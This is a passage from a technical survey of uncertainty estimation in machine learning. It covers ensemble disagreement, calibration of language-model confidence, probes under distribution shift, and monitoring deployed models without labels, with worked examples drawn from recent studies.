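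They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data. The advice suits deep ensembles, but some estimates in their own experiments were too high. With 100 data points, a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an epistemic variance of 2.1, about 50 times the variance across fresh data sets.

### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

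The size of the networks also affects how much they disagree. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case where the reason is clear. Suppose an engineer groups many networks into several ensembles and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the ensembles' averages disagree. If individual networks' probabilities for a class vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of 16 vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The networks still disagree as much, but nearly all the disagreement is now inside the groups. As the groups grow, the measured epistemic uncertainty approaches zero, whether or not the predictions are right.

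Kirsch confirmed this by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement gradually became worse at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

He suggests that a single wide network may also act like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. Two wide networks would then agree for the same reason two large ensembles do. In his experiments with handwritten digits, ensembles of ten wider networks disagreed less than ensembles of narrower ones, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same.

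As further evidence, Kirsch took one wide network and searched for ten subsets of its weights that could each classify digits. These subnetworks showed much of the disagreement found in a separately trained ensemble. This fits his explanation but, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove it. The ensemble of subnetworks was also worse at detecting the clothing pictures than the original network's softmax entropy.

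Detection can improve even when networks disagree less. In the digit experiments, wider networks became slightly better at separating digits from clothing because they ranked the inputs better, even though their uncertainty values shrank. But Kirsch cites another study in which detection became much worse as networks trained on CIFAR-10 got larger. In either case, an alarm threshold set on small networks may stop working when an engineer replaces them with larger ones. For example, a threshold of 0.1 bits would never trigger an alarm if disagreement among the new networks never exceeded 0.05 bits.

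### Little gain in graph networks

Much of the evidence for ensembles comes from image classification. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tests them on graph neural networks, which are designed for data with connections, such as molecules, websites and roads. In these networks, each node repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours.

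The worst result came from estimating traffic speeds at road locations without sensors. The simplest baseline predicted the same bell curve everywhere and scored 1.37 on negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. A single graph network scored 2.51 and an ensemble of five scored 2.39. Their speed estimates were more accurate than the baseline's, so the poor scores came from overconfidence. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the sensors, scored 0.98.

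On six other data sets, the ensembles beat the simple baseline but improved little on a single network. In classification, they gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most 14%. Well-known studies in computer vision had found gains of around 20%. Under covariate shift, where errors grew and more disagreement would have been useful, Vieira and colleagues found gains below 3%.

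Even these small gains came mostly from better predictions. For the regression tasks, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. The likelihood barely changed on two of the three data sets, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimate contributed almost nothing there.

They trace the lack of disagreement to smoothing. All the members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there. Combining information from neighbours also keeps the predictions for neighbouring nodes similar, so the members can't diverge far before reaching another labelled node. For members that fit the labels exactly, the total epistemic variance over all nodes satisfies

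$$V_{\mathrm{epi}}\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda} .$$

Here the energy of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences between neighbours, $\rho$ is a limit on the members' average energy, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least energy that fits the labels. The constant $\lambda$ is larger when the graph connects unlabelled nodes more closely to labelled ones. For one unlabelled node between two labelled ones, $\lambda=2$, so if $\rho$ exceeds $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ by 0.02, the variance is at most 0.01. With nine unlabelled nodes in a row between them, $\lambda$ is about 0.098 and the variance limit rises to about 0.023 per node.

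Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because a Bayesian graph network of the same family scored 1.32 on the traffic task, slightly better than the simple baseline, and the bound doesn't explain the difference. Still, the study is a good reason to measure an ensemble's disagreement on the task at hand before relying on it, since success with photographs doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

### When the ranking survives

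An uncertainty estimate that is badly calibrated under shift may still rank errors well enough to be useful. The strongest recent evidence for this is in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, the study mentioned earlier. Strong noise and blur ruined a model's outlines of blood vessels in retinal photographs, but lowered the AUROC of its uncertainty only from 0.765 to 0.655. Since 0.5 is chance, though, the uncertainty score lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

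The benefit of sending uncertain pixels to a person did not fall steadily as the shift grew stronger. On clean images, sending each image's most uncertain pixels for review cut the error rate among the remaining pixels by 45.6%. Under mild noise and blur, the cut was only 7.9%, although the overlap score (Dice) was still 0.517, compared with 0.764 on clean images. Under strong noise and blur, the cut was 25.0%. Sending random pixels would leave the error rate about the same, so the uncertainty score was of little help under mild shift even though its AUROC was 0.648. The test set had only 20 images, and the AUROC without any shift ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across five splits of the training images, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

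Natural shift did less damage. On two other collections of retinal photographs, taken with different cameras and, in one case, from children instead of adults, the model's overlap score fell from 0.791 to about 0.727. The AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other. The new cameras seem to have added errors mainly where the model was already unsure, such as at thin vessels and edges.

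The method used to estimate uncertainty also mattered. On the original test images, Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 0.722 and an ensemble of five networks had 0.833. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* achieved 0.881 with a single network by comparing its outputs for six flipped and rotated versions of each image. Errors clustered at vessel edges and tips, where rotating the image was likely to change the output. This method measures the network's sensitivity to flips and rotations, so it will miss errors that are the same in all six versions.

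### Testing whether the disagreement is the right size

Most evaluations judge epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects errors or unfamiliar inputs. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a direct test of its size, for problems with two possible outcomes. An ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, among cases that receive the same set of member predictions, the outcome occurs as often as the average prediction says. Writing $\phi$ for a member's prediction and $r$ for the true frequency in such a group, this is the same as requiring

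$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-\phi)^2\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}(\phi).$$

The left side equals $(r-\bar\phi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$, so the two sides match only when the average $\bar\phi$ is correct.

Suppose an ensemble of two networks gives an average prediction of 0.7 in two equally large groups of cases. In the first group, both networks predict 0.7, and the event happens 80% of the time. In the second, they predict 0.5 and 0.9, and the event happens 60% of the time. The ensemble looks perfectly calibrated by the ordinary measure, because the event happens in 70% of cases overall. Hoarau's test compares the networks' average squared error, measured against each group's event rate, with the variance of their predictions. The error and variance are 0.01 and 0 in the first group and 0.05 and 0.04 in the second, a mismatch of 0.01 in each.

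Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the predictions carries no information about the outcome beyond what their average gives. In the example, disagreement adds information because it separates the 60% cases from the 80% ones. So if disagreement helps an overseer predict errors among answers with the same confidence, the ensemble's probabilities must be miscalibrated.

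The test requires knowing the correct answers, and it can find an error the networks share only if their outputs separate the affected cases from the rest. An ensemble whose networks all gave 90% on every case, like the model described earlier, would pass as long as the mix of cases stayed the same. The number of possible groups also grows exponentially with the number of networks, so Hoarau suggests clustering similar sets of predictions.

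In experiments on CIFAR-10, recast as ten yes-or-no tasks, Monte Carlo dropout and a close relative were among the best calibrated by this measure. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the worst of the methods the test was designed for. Bayesian logistic regression was nearly perfect on artificial data that suited its straight-line boundary but did poorly on CIFAR-10. Hoarau did not test the methods under distribution shift, so we don't know whether a good score on familiar data would hold up better under shift than ordinary calibration did in the 2019 benchmark.

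## Confidence in language models

A classifier's confidence is part of its output, but a language model outputs text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An engineer therefore has to choose how to estimate the likelihood that an answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) lists four methods: token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and probes.

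### Four ways to measure confidence

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the sequence probability of answer $y$ to question $x$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A language model's sequence probability is the probability of one exact wording, which can differ a lot from the probability that the answer is right. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It's Paris", neither answer gets more than 0.5, even though the model would never name another city. Sequence probability also falls as answers get longer. With a probability of 0.95 per token, it is 0.86 for a three-token answer and about 0.00004 for a 200-token answer. Engineers often correct for length by averaging over tokens, but then the many unimportant words in a long answer can outweigh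 the few that decide whether it is right.

Another problem, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, is that once a model's written reasoning includes "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of "C" as the final answer is high because the text already contains it.

Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Users can ask for it through any chat interface, but the figure is generated text and follows human habits. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five per cent.

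An engineer can measure agreement by asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If 17 of 20 runs give the same date, confidence in that date is 0.85. This takes 20 times as much computation as a single answer, and the engineer needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers match.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Engineers collect answers, mark them right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the marks. The probe adds very little computation to each answer. But it needs access to the model's internals, and new questions can differ from those in its training data.

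### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses in advance. Five of the models were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer. The other six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The questions covered general knowledge, science, logic puzzles from law school entrance tests, reading comprehension, and detecting made-up answers.

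The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

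Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached. It guesses the age at which they will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability. If $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, then for a person who has reached age $a$, a guess $k$ is within $r$ years with probability

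$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. The tables also show the best probability any guess could achieve, so no one has to judge how hard a question is.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest versions, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

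Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. Their calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 instead of 0.48. The worst model was Claude Haiku 3, an Anthropic chat model from 2024, which averaged 79.8% confidence when the true probability averaged 53.0%. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, much like that of the model that outputs 90% every time.

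This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two groups of models also differ in size and training. The models may also have seen the life tables in training. For the ordinary question sets, the researchers kept only questions that every model answered in the required format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

Newer models may be better calibrated, but published figures are harder to find for calibration than for accuracy. Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, ranks models by accuracy and also reports a calibration error computed from each model's stated confidence. The hard–easy effect would make most models look overconfident on questions this difficult, so the calibration error is a poor guide to their calibration on everyday questions.

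### How post-training changes confidence

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, hold conversations and solve problems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the two stages in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It measures the probability each model gave to every option in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

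With post-training, average accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, but calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.193. Putting the question in the chat format that users normally see raised accuracy to 73% and calibration error to 0.220. The smallest Gemma model had the largest increase in calibration error, from 0.062 to 0.421. One likely cause is the reward used in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they were correct.

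Post-training comes in several forms, and their effects differ. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems:

- Supervised fine-tuning: the model imitated correct solutions written by a larger model.
- Reinforcement learning: the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.
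- On-policy distillation: the model wrote its own solutions, and a larger model supplied the probabilities it should have given to each token.

They measured confidence from the $k$ most likely candidates for the next token:

$$c=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in \text{top }k}\log p(v).$$

If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so $c$ is high. The researchers then tested whether $c$ was useful at three points. Before the reasoning began, they used it to predict which problems the model would solve. During reasoning, they stopped attempts whose confidence fell too low. Afterwards, they kept the most confident tenth of the finished attempts and took a majority vote among them.

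| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all attempts | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was misleading because it tended to be higher on the problems the model went on to fail. Its confidence in finished attempts, however, was the most useful of all. After on-policy distillation, early confidence was informative, but late in the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. Supervised fine-tuning worked best for stopping attempts early. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, stopping the attempts with the lowest confidence raised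 accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens.

The study covers one small model on mathematics only, and two of its four test sets have just 30 problems each, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a confidence signal validated at one point in a model's work could be misleading at another, and a new round of post-training could reverse it.

### More confidence in its own answers

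Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Two versions used the same question and answer, but the answer appeared as the model's own reply in one and as part of the user's message in the other.

The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they stated their confidence as a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". It was 16 points when the researchers asked whether the answer was true and used the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence. The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35 in the larger Qwen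 model.

The researchers tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and many were ones the model would not have chosen. The bias therefore comes at least partly from the answer's position in the conversation, and not just from a model's preference for answers it finds likely. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for the model's confidence may therefore be a simple remedy. On average, this reduced calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked. Because of this bias, an agent that reviews its own work in the same conversation will also tend to be too confident in it.

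### Probes under five degrees of shift

Researchers have had high hopes for probes because a model's activations often contain information about correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. Published results conflict on how well probes handle unfamiliar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that no two of the earlier studies they surveyed used the same combination of test sets, and that 54% tried only one kind of distribution shift. They therefore built a common test, ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes with it.

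ProbeDrift keeps the test questions fixed and changes the data used to train the probe. There are six test sets, three with short answers and three with long ones, such as summaries of news articles. For each of them, the researchers trained probes on 1,800 examples from one of five sources, which they order from the most familiar to the least:

1. the same data set as the test
2. a mixture of other data sets, some with the same task
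3. one other data set with the same task
4. several data sets with a different task
5. one data set with a different task

The score is the prediction–rejection ratio. The tester discards answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve, $A$, is then compared with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{estimate}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

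A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. A negative score means the answers marked as uncertain were on the whole better than the rest. Like AUROC, the ratio measures discrimination and is unaffected by calibration.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets in each group.

| Answers | Method | Same data | Mixture | One set, same task | Several sets, other task | One set, other task |
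|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Activation probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short | Activation probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short | Attention probe, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Short | Probe combined with sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Short | Sequence probability alone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
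| Long | Activation probe, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long | Attention probe, two layers | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Long | Sequence probability alone | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The middle-layer probe and the attention probe both scored 0.63 on familiar short answers. When they were trained on a single data set for a different task, the middle-layer probe's score fell to 0.32 and the attention probe's to −0.36. An overseer who used the attention probe to choose answers for review would then have done worse than by choosing at random. Only one method beat plain sequence probability on unfamiliar data, by 0.02 and only under the mildest shift. Gemma-2-9B, the other model in the study, showed a similar pattern.

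The scores in the sequence probability row are all the same because the method uses no training data and so can't be affected by changes to it. This means the method avoids the probes' sensitivity to training data, but not that it works equally well on every kind of input. On long answers it was no better than chance, and the probes were also close to chance unless their training data matched the test.

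The scores also don't fall steadily from left to right. The middle-layer probe did better when trained on several data sets from another task (0.35) than on one data set from the same task (0.26). Variety in the training data may therefore matter as much as similarity to the test. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several factors, including variety, answer length and task difficulty.

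### Why the probes fail

Stacey and colleagues found that a model's activations still contain information about correctness on unfamiliar tasks, since simple linear probes could do well when trained and tested separately on each kind of data. But the relation between the activations and correctness seemed to have changed. When the researchers projected the activations onto two dimensions chosen to predict correctness on the training data, good and bad answers were partly separated on that data set but largely mixed together on a different task.

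As a simplified example, suppose two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, vary from answer to answer. In trivia questions, right answers have a high $a_1$, and $a_2$ is irrelevant. In summaries, good answers have a high $a_2$, and $a_1$ is irrelevant. A probe trained on trivia learns to rely on $a_1$, so its output on summaries is unrelated to correctness, even though a probe trained on summaries could predict correctness from $a_2$. If a high $a_1$ were instead associated with bad summaries, the trivia probe would rank bad summaries above good ones. For the probe, this is concept shift, because the same activations now correspond to a different probability that the answer is right.

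Several design choices made little difference on familiar data but a large difference elsewhere. On a smaller group of test sets, averaged over the two language models, a middle-layer probe scored 0.58 on familiar data and a last-layer probe, the default in several earlier methods, scored 0.52. On a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. The way a probe combines information from an answer's tokens made even less difference on familiar data, where averaging over all the tokens scored 0.58 and using only the last token scored 0.57. On a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have no reason to prefer the average.

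How badly the probes failed depends partly on the grading method. The main results use a program that checks factual consistency. When another language model graded the answers, the middle-layer probe kept 66% of its familiar-data score under the largest shift on short answers, compared with 51% when the program graded them. On long answers, it scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on unfamiliar data, which is better than chance but weak. The study covers only two fairly small models from 2024.

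Stacey and colleagues tried a simple fix that measures how far each answer's activations lie from the training data and relies more on sequence probability as the distance grows. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 on unfamiliar data. On long answers, it was close to chance on unfamiliar data because sequence probability was no better than the probe. In its current form, the method can only rank answers in a batch, not score them one at a time.

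### Training models to state better confidence

An alternative is to train the language model itself to state accurate confidence. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before answering. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the share of correct attempts, $\hat p$, becomes the target. A stated confidence of $s$ earns a reward of $-(s-\hat p)^2$. If six of eight attempts are correct, the target is 0.75, and stating 0.95 earns a reward of $-0.04$.

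The confidence reward applies only to the tokens that state confidence, while a separate correctness reward applies to the answer. A model trained first for correctness and then for confidence alone learned to state a confidence near zero and decline to answer, so its stated confidence was accurate but it gave no useful answers.

CoCA trained only on mathematics but also improved calibration on other subjects. For a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), calibration error fell from 0.52 to 0.10 on mathematics, from 0.22 to 0.16 on programming, and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. A probe trained on the same data had an error of 0.12 on mathematics but 0.71 on programming. About 77% of the programming answers were right, so most of that error must have come from confidence that was far too low.

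Finlay and colleagues argue that a single confidence figure can't serve both before and after the reasoning. Their method, CALIBER, trains the model to state its confidence at both points. The target for the first figure is the success rate over all attempts at the problem, as in CoCA. The target for the second is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared CALIBER with a simplified version of CoCA without its separate rewards.

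| Test | Simplified CoCA, accuracy | Simplified CoCA, calibration error | CALIBER, calibration error | CALIBER, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

On mathematics, the two methods had almost the same calibration error. But the simplified CoCA model had an AUROC of 0.508, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The figures in the table are consistent with a model that gave a confidence of about 0.80 for nearly every answer. That would be about 0.03 below its accuracy on mathematics and 0.19, 0.18 and 0.75 above its accuracy on the other three tests, and all four gaps are close to the errors in the table. This is a real example of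 the fault in the model that outputs 90% every time, and anyone who measured only calibration on familiar problems would have missed it.

CALIBER's advantage came partly from matching each figure to the right target. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets in a smaller model, calibration error fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but rose on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. Again, the problem did not show up on the familiar test. Even with the correct targets, the model remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where only about 5% of its answers were right.

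Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a general obstacle to such training in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, though they got many questions wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what a model tries, and the researchers prove that the push towards or away from a confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 0.3 once in a thousand answers, rewarding that value has little effect, even when 0.3 would be the right confidence.

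They therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples with confidence values spread across the whole range. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the average calibration error of all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, on mathematics and on eight other kinds of test. CoCA's error on the unfamiliar tests fell from 0.241 to 0.189. With the extra step, all five methods still had errors between 0.17 and 0.19 on those tests, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model. The benefits of training can carry over to new tasks, but a good result on familiar tasks is a poor guide to how much error will remain on new ones.

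### Agreement and errors a model repeats

Measuring confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree requires no known correct answers, which makes it attractive for a model already in use. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reduces the computation this takes. The method generates only two answers to each of several hundred questions and records whether they match. One pair gives little information about its own question, so the method pools the pairs. If answers with a token-based confidence of about 0.9 match a second answer 70% of the time, the method converts 0.9 to 0.7. After this, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

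Across 36 combinations of models and data sets, the method reduced average calibration error from 0.197 for token probabilities to 0.069. A version that also learned a new confidence score from the model's activations had an error of 0.083 but ranked answers better. Calibrating with correct answers reduced the error to 0.051. When the new questions came from a different language or data set, the version with the learned score had an error of 0.110, compared with 0.175 for token probabilities. The version without the learned score was less robust, and its error when transferred between two sets of mathematics problems was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the unadjusted probabilities.

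The method calibrates confidence to agreement, which is only a substitute for correctness. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, $S$ the chance that another run gives the same answer, and $Z$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zollo and colleagues split the calibration error at each level of confidence into two parts:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr| .$$

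The first part is the gap between confidence and agreement. The engineer can make this gap as small as they like by collecting more pairs of answers, provided that new questions resemble the old ones. The second part is the gap between agreement and correctness, which the engineer cannot detect by repeating questions, however many answers they collect.

A model might answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly on every run and give the same wrong answer on every run to each of the other 200. Every pair of answers to the same question would match, so the method would assign a confidence of 1.00 to all 1,000 answers. The first part of the error would be zero and the second would be 0.20, even with a hundred runs per question. Members of an ensemble can also share an error, but shared errors are harder to avoid across runs of a language model because all the runs use the same weights. GPT-5 failed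 19 coding tasks on every run, which shows that a model can be consistently wrong in practice.

How closely the agreement among a model's repeated answers matches its accuracy depends on the subject. When Zollo and colleagues measured agreement directly with 100 extra answers per question, its calibration error was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions. A model that slips in a calculation may well get a different result on the next run, but it is likely to repeat a false fact it has learned each time. Measuring the gap between agreement and accuracy for a particular model and subject requires marking some of the model's answers.

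## Monitoring a deployed model without correct answers

Once a model is in use, the correct answers may arrive late or never. It can take years to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends, and nobody learns how a patient would have fared under a different treatment (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025, *Suitability Filter*). Without the correct answers, a monitor can use only the new inputs, the model's outputs and the old labelled data.

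### Identical data, different accuracy

Suppose a program predicts flu for every patient with a cough. Of the 1,000 patients in its test data, 100 had flu, and 90 of them coughed. Of the 900 without flu, 90 coughed. The program was right about 900 patients, or 90%.

Later, half of all patients cough, compared with 18% in the test data. There are several possible explanations:

- Flu epidemic: half the patients now have flu, which causes a cough as often as before. The program is still right 90% of the time.
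- New referrals: other clinics are sending more coughing patients, and half of the coughing patients have flu, as before. The program is right about 74% of the time.
- New virus: another infection with the same cough has displaced flu, and nobody has flu. The program is right 50% of the time.

In all three cases, the monitor receives the same data, 500 coughs and 500 predictions of flu per thousand patients. Every statistic computed from these data is the same in each case, so no monitor can distinguish 90% accuracy from 50%. If the new virus had left the share of coughing patients at 18%, there would have been no change to detect.

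*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Suppose we know the old distribution of inputs and answers, $p_s(x,y)$, and the new distribution of inputs, $p_t(x)$. We can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift leave only one possible distribution of answers given inputs, $p_t(y\mid x)$. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data, and no method works for every kind of shift.

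Two common assumptions are strong enough. One is covariate shift with no new inputs outside the range of the old ones. The analyst can then weight each old error by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. In the flu example, the weight is 0.50/0.18 for a patient who coughs and 0.50/0.82 for one who doesn't, so the estimated error is

$$0.09\times\frac{0.50}{0.18}+0.01\times\frac{0.50}{0.82}\approx 0.256 .$$

The other assumption is label shift, where the weights are $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. If flu still causes a cough in 90% of cases and other patients still cough 10% of the time, half the new patients must have flu. The estimated error is then

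$$0.01\times\frac{0.50}{0.10}+0.09\times\frac{0.50}{0.90}=0.10 .$$

The covariate-shift estimate is right for the new referrals and the label-shift estimate is right for the epidemic, but neither is right for the new virus. The data don't show which assumption to make.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. For a single measurement, such as patients' age, analysts often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values:

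$$D=\max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr| .$$

Photographs have too many dimensions to test directly, so the analyst can test a classifier's output probabilities instead, a method called black box shift detection. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports that in earlier work, detecting artificial changes such as cropping and rotation took about 200 images. It also warns that compressing the data can hide a change, since different distributions of images may produce the same distribution of outputs.

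A classifier two-sample test trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on held-out examples, the inputs have changed. With 200 held-out examples, half of them new, random guessing would get 120 or more right about 0.3% of the time. With 20 examples, it would get 12 or more right about 25% of the time, so 60% accuracy would be weak evidence of a change.

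Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the tests detect changes too small to matter. If the mean of a normally distributed measurement moves by a twentieth of its standard deviation, the largest gap $D$ is only about 0.02. But with 100,000 values from each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at about 0.006. Even a large change may be harmless. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) gives the example of a feature that is pure noise. Shifting it changes the data, but should not make the model worse. Mougan and Nielsen, who wrote the paper, warn that such alarms lead to unnecessary retraining.

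Out-of-distribution scores judge one input at a time. Some estimate how probable the input is under the training distribution. Others use the network's internal features $h$. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far they lie from the average $\mu_c$ for class $c$:

$$d_c^2=(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) .$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the ordinary spread of the features, so a small departure counts for more in a direction where they hardly vary. A newer version, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the input's distance to the average of all the classes. This reduces the influence of features that don't help tell the classes apart.

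A model can handle an unusual input correctly and fail on a familiar one, so novelty scores don't always detect failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) evaluates two such scores on simulated robot arms doing altered versions of familiar tasks. One score measured the distance from clusters of ordinary successful runs. It separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.948 on one set of tasks but 0.362 on another, where the failures tended to look more familiar than the successes.

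### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

The simplest accuracy estimate is the model's average confidence on the new data. It is correct only if average confidence equals accuracy on that data, which is what is in doubt. It would miss the failure of a model that reports 90% confidence on every input. A refinement starts from the accuracy on the old data and subtracts any fall in average confidence. It has the same weakness, because it assumes that confidence falls as much as accuracy.

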